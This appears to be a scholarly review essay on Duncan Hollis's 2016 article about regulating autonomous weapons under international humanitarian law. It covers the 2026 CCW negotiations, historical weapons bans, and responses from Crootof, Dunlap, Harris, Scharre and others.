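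The talks were due to end on Friday 20 November but ran past four o'clock on Saturday morning. The fullest account of the night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, which supports a treaty, but Reuters also reports hours of argument over a few words and an outcome weakened by Russian opposition. The majority first gave up its demand for a binding protocol. At about two o'clock the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone by half past three.

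The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it will be legally binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

A forum that voted by majority would very likely have opened treaty negotiations, so the choice of the CCW affected the result. But another forum might not have protected more civilians, because Russia and the United States could refuse to join a treaty made elsewhere and would be under less pressure to explain themselves. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW. The ICRC president already raised human control over warfare at the UN Security Council on 24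 November (ICRC, 2026). The Council can impose obligations on every state, but Russia and the United States have vetoes there too.

### Military advantage, humanity and inevitability

Hollis gives three reasons for using autonomous systems. They may offer a military advantage, because they have better sensors, process information faster, feel no emotion and don't need to protect themselves. They may serve humanity if they distinguish civilians from fighters more reliably than people do, or cause less harm. They may also be a practical necessity, because the technology is coming "whether States want it or not".

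The first two are reasons to have the weapons, but do not by themselves explain why the law should regulate them. Hollis makes a better point when he asks how autonomous systems change the balance between military necessity and humanity. Because a robot has no fear of death, it could save civilians by waiting until a suspicious figure actually raises a gun. But it could also endanger civilians if ordered to storm a house where the army would not risk soldiers.

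The humanitarian argument could even imply a duty to use these weapons. Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm when choosing their means of attack. If an available autonomous weapon were more accurate, a commander who chose a less accurate one might be acting unlawfully.

The third reason's forecast has proved partly right. Reuters describes growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in conflicts including those in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Pentagon has set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. But activists told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that armies' deployment of drones able to strike independently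 was still limited to select instances.

States chose these developments when they paid for the weapons and created the military commands. Research on AI may be very hard to stop, but letting a weapon select people as targets is a further decision. Hollis's argument from speed is strongest for defence against missiles and cyber operations, where a person may have only seconds to react. The Department of Defense directive reflects this by exempting from senior review some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. Speed is a much weaker reason to let a machine choose whom to kill in a village that soldiers have watched for a week.

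Hollis doubts that a ban would be enough. He writes that bans "did not work for the submarine or the crossbow" and that the campaign against landmines is incomplete. The crossbow is a poor comparison because the church council that condemned its use against Christians in 1139 had no inspectors and little power over armies. States never brought a general ban on submarines into force. They discussed one at The Hague in 1899, and Britain pressed for one in 1921 and 1922, but other naval powers refused. Germany did evade the ban that the Treaty of Versailles imposed on it alone, and in the Second World War navies on both sides ignored rules meant to protect merchant crews from submarines.

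Hollis adds that chemical and biological weapons "still remain in use". His footnote supports this for chemical weapons in Syria but gives no evidence for biological ones. Continued use is also the wrong test of a ban, which can save many lives without ending every violation. By 2023 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, although five countries that border Russia have recently left it. The closest precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which CCW states adopted in 1995, before such lasers had become an ordinary weapon of war, and they have not become one since.

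These successes do not show that a ban on autonomous weapons would work. Inspectors can count mines or drums of nerve agent, but as Anderson and colleagues argued, a weapon's autonomy may depend on a software setting. Armies also expect more from autonomous weapons than they did from blinding lasers. A narrower ban might be easier to defend. In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. Inspectors would still struggle to check a drone's software, but investigators could at least ask why an unsupervised weapon had fired on a person.

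## How has the article been received?

Hollis's essay has attracted very little published discussion. Nobody seems to have reviewed or replied to it, and its clearest trace in later scholarship is a bibliography entry.

Two international law blogs mentioned the essay in January 2016, before the journal published it. Hollis announced it himself on Opinio Juris, where the only comment is a joke from a reader who signed as "computer" and complained of being unable to take part after getting a sum wrong. Two days later, International Law Reporter reprinted the abstract without commentary in a post titled *Hollis* (2016).

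In November 2019, researchers at the Graduate Institute in Geneva included Hollis's essay in the LAWS & War Crimes Project's *Bibliography* (2019), in a section of 55 works on the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. They did not comment on individual works or claim that the list was complete. They listed six other essays from the same journal issue in that section and a seventh under responsibility, so they had evidently gone through the issue and chosen more than half of it. The listing shows that they found the essay relevant, but not that they thought it important.

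### Later work on the same questions

Hollis's most distinctive suggestion is probably that IHL might bind a weapon directly, so later writers had most reason to cite him on that. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis at Lancaster, considers the closely related question of whether lawmakers could give robots legal personality. Hughes cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo and a draft report on "electronic persons" for a European Parliament committee there, but not Hollis. Floridi's article, written with J.W. Sanders, dates from 2004, so scholars were writing about the idea long before the Temple workshop.

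Hughes rejects legal personality for weapons because it would move responsibility from the people who caused the harm to a fictional entity. He cites the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors tried to recover their losses from the member states, but the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that they could not, because the council was a separate legal person. Hollis's point that several actors can share responsibility answers part of this objection, but the tin case shows that the law does not always allow this. States that made weapons into legal persons would have to state expressly that humans remained liable.

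Hughes would instead treat the weapon as a legal agent, which acts for others and bears no responsibility. He argues that a soldier can refuse an unlawful order, whereas a weapon follows its programming and instructions. Responsibility therefore lies with the people who control it: the politicians who decide to fight with it, the officials who review and approve it, the developers who determine how it recognises targets, and the troops who use it.

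Hollis is also missing from the introduction to *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, a long 2017 survey by Ford, a US Army lawyer. That omission means less, because the introduction mostly lists institutions.

There is also no evidence that the essay contributed to later writing on autonomous cyber operations or to calls for treaty talks outside the CCW, although both concern similar questions.

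### The rest of the issue

The contents page of the Temple International & Comparative Law Journal issue lists thirteen essays. Hollis's takes up the first fifteen pages, and the others appear to follow in alphabetical order of author, which suggests that the editors treated his as an introduction. Paul Walker's essay is not listed, and Hollis cites Rebecca Crootof's under a different title from the published one. He was probably working from drafts or a list of planned contributions, and Walker's essay may never have appeared in the journal.

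Several other contributors took firm positions on matters that Hollis left open. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, discusses meaningful human control, which many states supported without agreeing on what it required. Crootof imagines three states that all accept the phrase. One thinks a person must approve each of the weapon's actions, another only wants a person to be able to veto them, and the third is satisfied because a person wrote the program.

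Crootof thinks this vagueness can be useful because states can often agree on a broad principle first and argue about its content later, as they did with the right to life despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment. But she wants a minimum, or "floor", so that no interpretation of human control weakens the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Crootof tests this against a definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. The definition would require a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Crootof replies that many existing weapons would not meet it. She quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who point out that people have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult". Under a strict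 reading, a commander might have to send a piloted bomber instead of a guided munition, even if the munition was more accurate and put fewer people at risk.

This is a good objection to that definition, but Crootof goes further and would reject any definition that prioritises human control if it means greater risk to soldiers and civilians. The three duties she sets as a minimum protect civilians, but they do not require an army to minimise the danger to its own troops. Someone who thinks it wrong to delegate killing to a machine might accept more danger to soldiers to keep humans in control, and those duties would not rule that out.

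Hollis mentions accountability only briefly, but it is the subject of Charles Dunlap's *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Dunlap criticises a 2015 Human Rights Watch report which argued that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the people involved in using autonomous weapons. He answers that nobody can guarantee accountability for any weapon, and that existing law provides enough tools to impose it where appropriate. He would rather develop norms to control the weapons than try to ban them.

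Crootof disagrees in a footnote. If a weapon seriously violates IHL even though everyone involved acted properly, no court could convict anyone, because international criminal law requires wilful conduct. She proposes "war torts", a system of international liability that would hold states at fault and compensate victims.

The two positions can be reconciled. If nobody acted wrongly, the lack of a conviction is not obviously a defect in the law, and Dunlap can say the same of accidents with ordinary weapons. Crootof's proposal is compatible with this because it does not require a court to find an individual guilty.

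### Are the weapons already here?

*Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, by the journalist Shane Harris (2016), takes the bluntest position in the issue and is subtitled "Killer Robots Are Here. Get Used To It." Harris argues that people will inevitably build weapons that kill without human direction, that people could conceivably teach machines to recognise when force is lawful, and that armies should build and use such weapons.

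Much of Hollis's evidence is about air power. He writes that destroying one ground target in the Second World War took 1,000 B-17 bombers with 10,000 crew. Sixteen aircraft with two men each destroyed a bridge in Hanoi in 1972. These figures show that more accurate bombs reduced the number of people needed for a raid, but not that a machine can tell a civilian from a fighter, because people still chose the targets.

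His other main example is the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Drawing on P.W. Singer's book *Wired for War*, Harris writes that the ship's Aegis targeting system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that none of the 18 people in the command crew would challenge it. This account fits poorly with his claim that machines could make fewer mistakes than people. The US Navy's inquiry would support that claim much better, because it found that Aegis had worked properly and that the crew had misread its data under stress.

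According to Hollis, Gary Brown, who helped to organise the workshop, also argued that autonomous weapons already exist, so objections to developing them come too late. Yet Hollis writes in the same essay that no fully autonomous "killer robots" exist. The two may differ only over the definition of an autonomous weapon, as other writers did over Iron Dome. Even if Brown is right that such weapons exist, states can still prohibit weapons that armies already have, as they did with anti-personnel mines.

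Horowitz's essay "Why Words Matter" is about the practical consequences of such definitions. Ford later showed that "engage", in the familiar phrase "select and engage targets", could refer to the moment when someone activates the weapon, when it selects a target, or when it applies force. Ford and most other writers choose the last. He also asks whether an Aegis operator who decides to fire based entirely on the system's data is adding anything to the decision or just pressing a button.

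Two other essays dealt with regulation more directly. Hollis refers readers to Michael Meier on how to conduct a legal review of an autonomous weapon, and to Sean Watts on whether such weapons are, in the words of Watts's title, "Regulation Tolerant or Regulation Resistant". Watts's question is a more useful way to approach past bans than Hollis's brief list of failures, because it directs attention to the features of a weapon that might make states accept limits on it. Hughes cites Watts when discussing whether the ban on blinding lasers is a good precedent.

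### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre's essay "Centaur Warfighting", named after the mythical creature that is part human and part horse, argued for combining humans and machines instead of choosing between them. *Conscientious Centaurs*, published by Marine Corps University, quotes his central claim that the best systems will combine human and machine intelligence. These systems would have the precision and reliability of automation and the flexibility of people when circumstances change.

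In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023), Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke reverse the centaur image. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, and they expect that in important areas of warfare an AI will direct a team of humans, rather than a human directing a team of robots. A NATO study cited in Harris's essay gives some support to their doubts about human direction. It found that performance fell by half on average when an operator controlled two drones instead of one. Better software may have eased that problem since, but if it did so by making more of the decisions, the team would be closer to a minotaur.

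Sparrow and Henschke cite both Scharre's Temple essay and his later book, *Army of None*, so the attention his idea received is not due to the essay alone. Still, he gave other writers a picture of future warfare to adopt or criticize.

Crootof's essay has been useful in a similar way. *Command Responsibility* (2021), an article on how to define meaningful human control, cites her for the point that ambiguous terms can help diplomats reach agreement, but objects that ambiguity does little for anyone who has to apply the term as a legal obligation. Hughes cites her when he argues that requiring meaningful human control of attacks would go beyond existing law.

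### Why Hollis may have drawn fewer citations

These examples are too few to rank the essays, but they suggest why Hollis's has been neglected. Scholars usually cite a work to support a claim or to dispute one, and Hollis makes few claims that would serve either purpose. He often borrows the distinctions he uses, so a lawyer who wants to contrast rules with standards can directly cite Daniel Bodansky and Kathleen Sullivan, whose work Hollis credits. His essay's place at the front of the issue may also have led readers to treat it as an introduction to the others.

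This is an inference, and some of the evidence is against it. The LAWS & War Crimes Project included Hollis in its sections on regulation and responsibility but left out Harris, whose thesis was much firmer. Besides asking questions, Hollis gave reasons for binding machines directly, and Hughes could have answered them when he rejected legal personality for robots.
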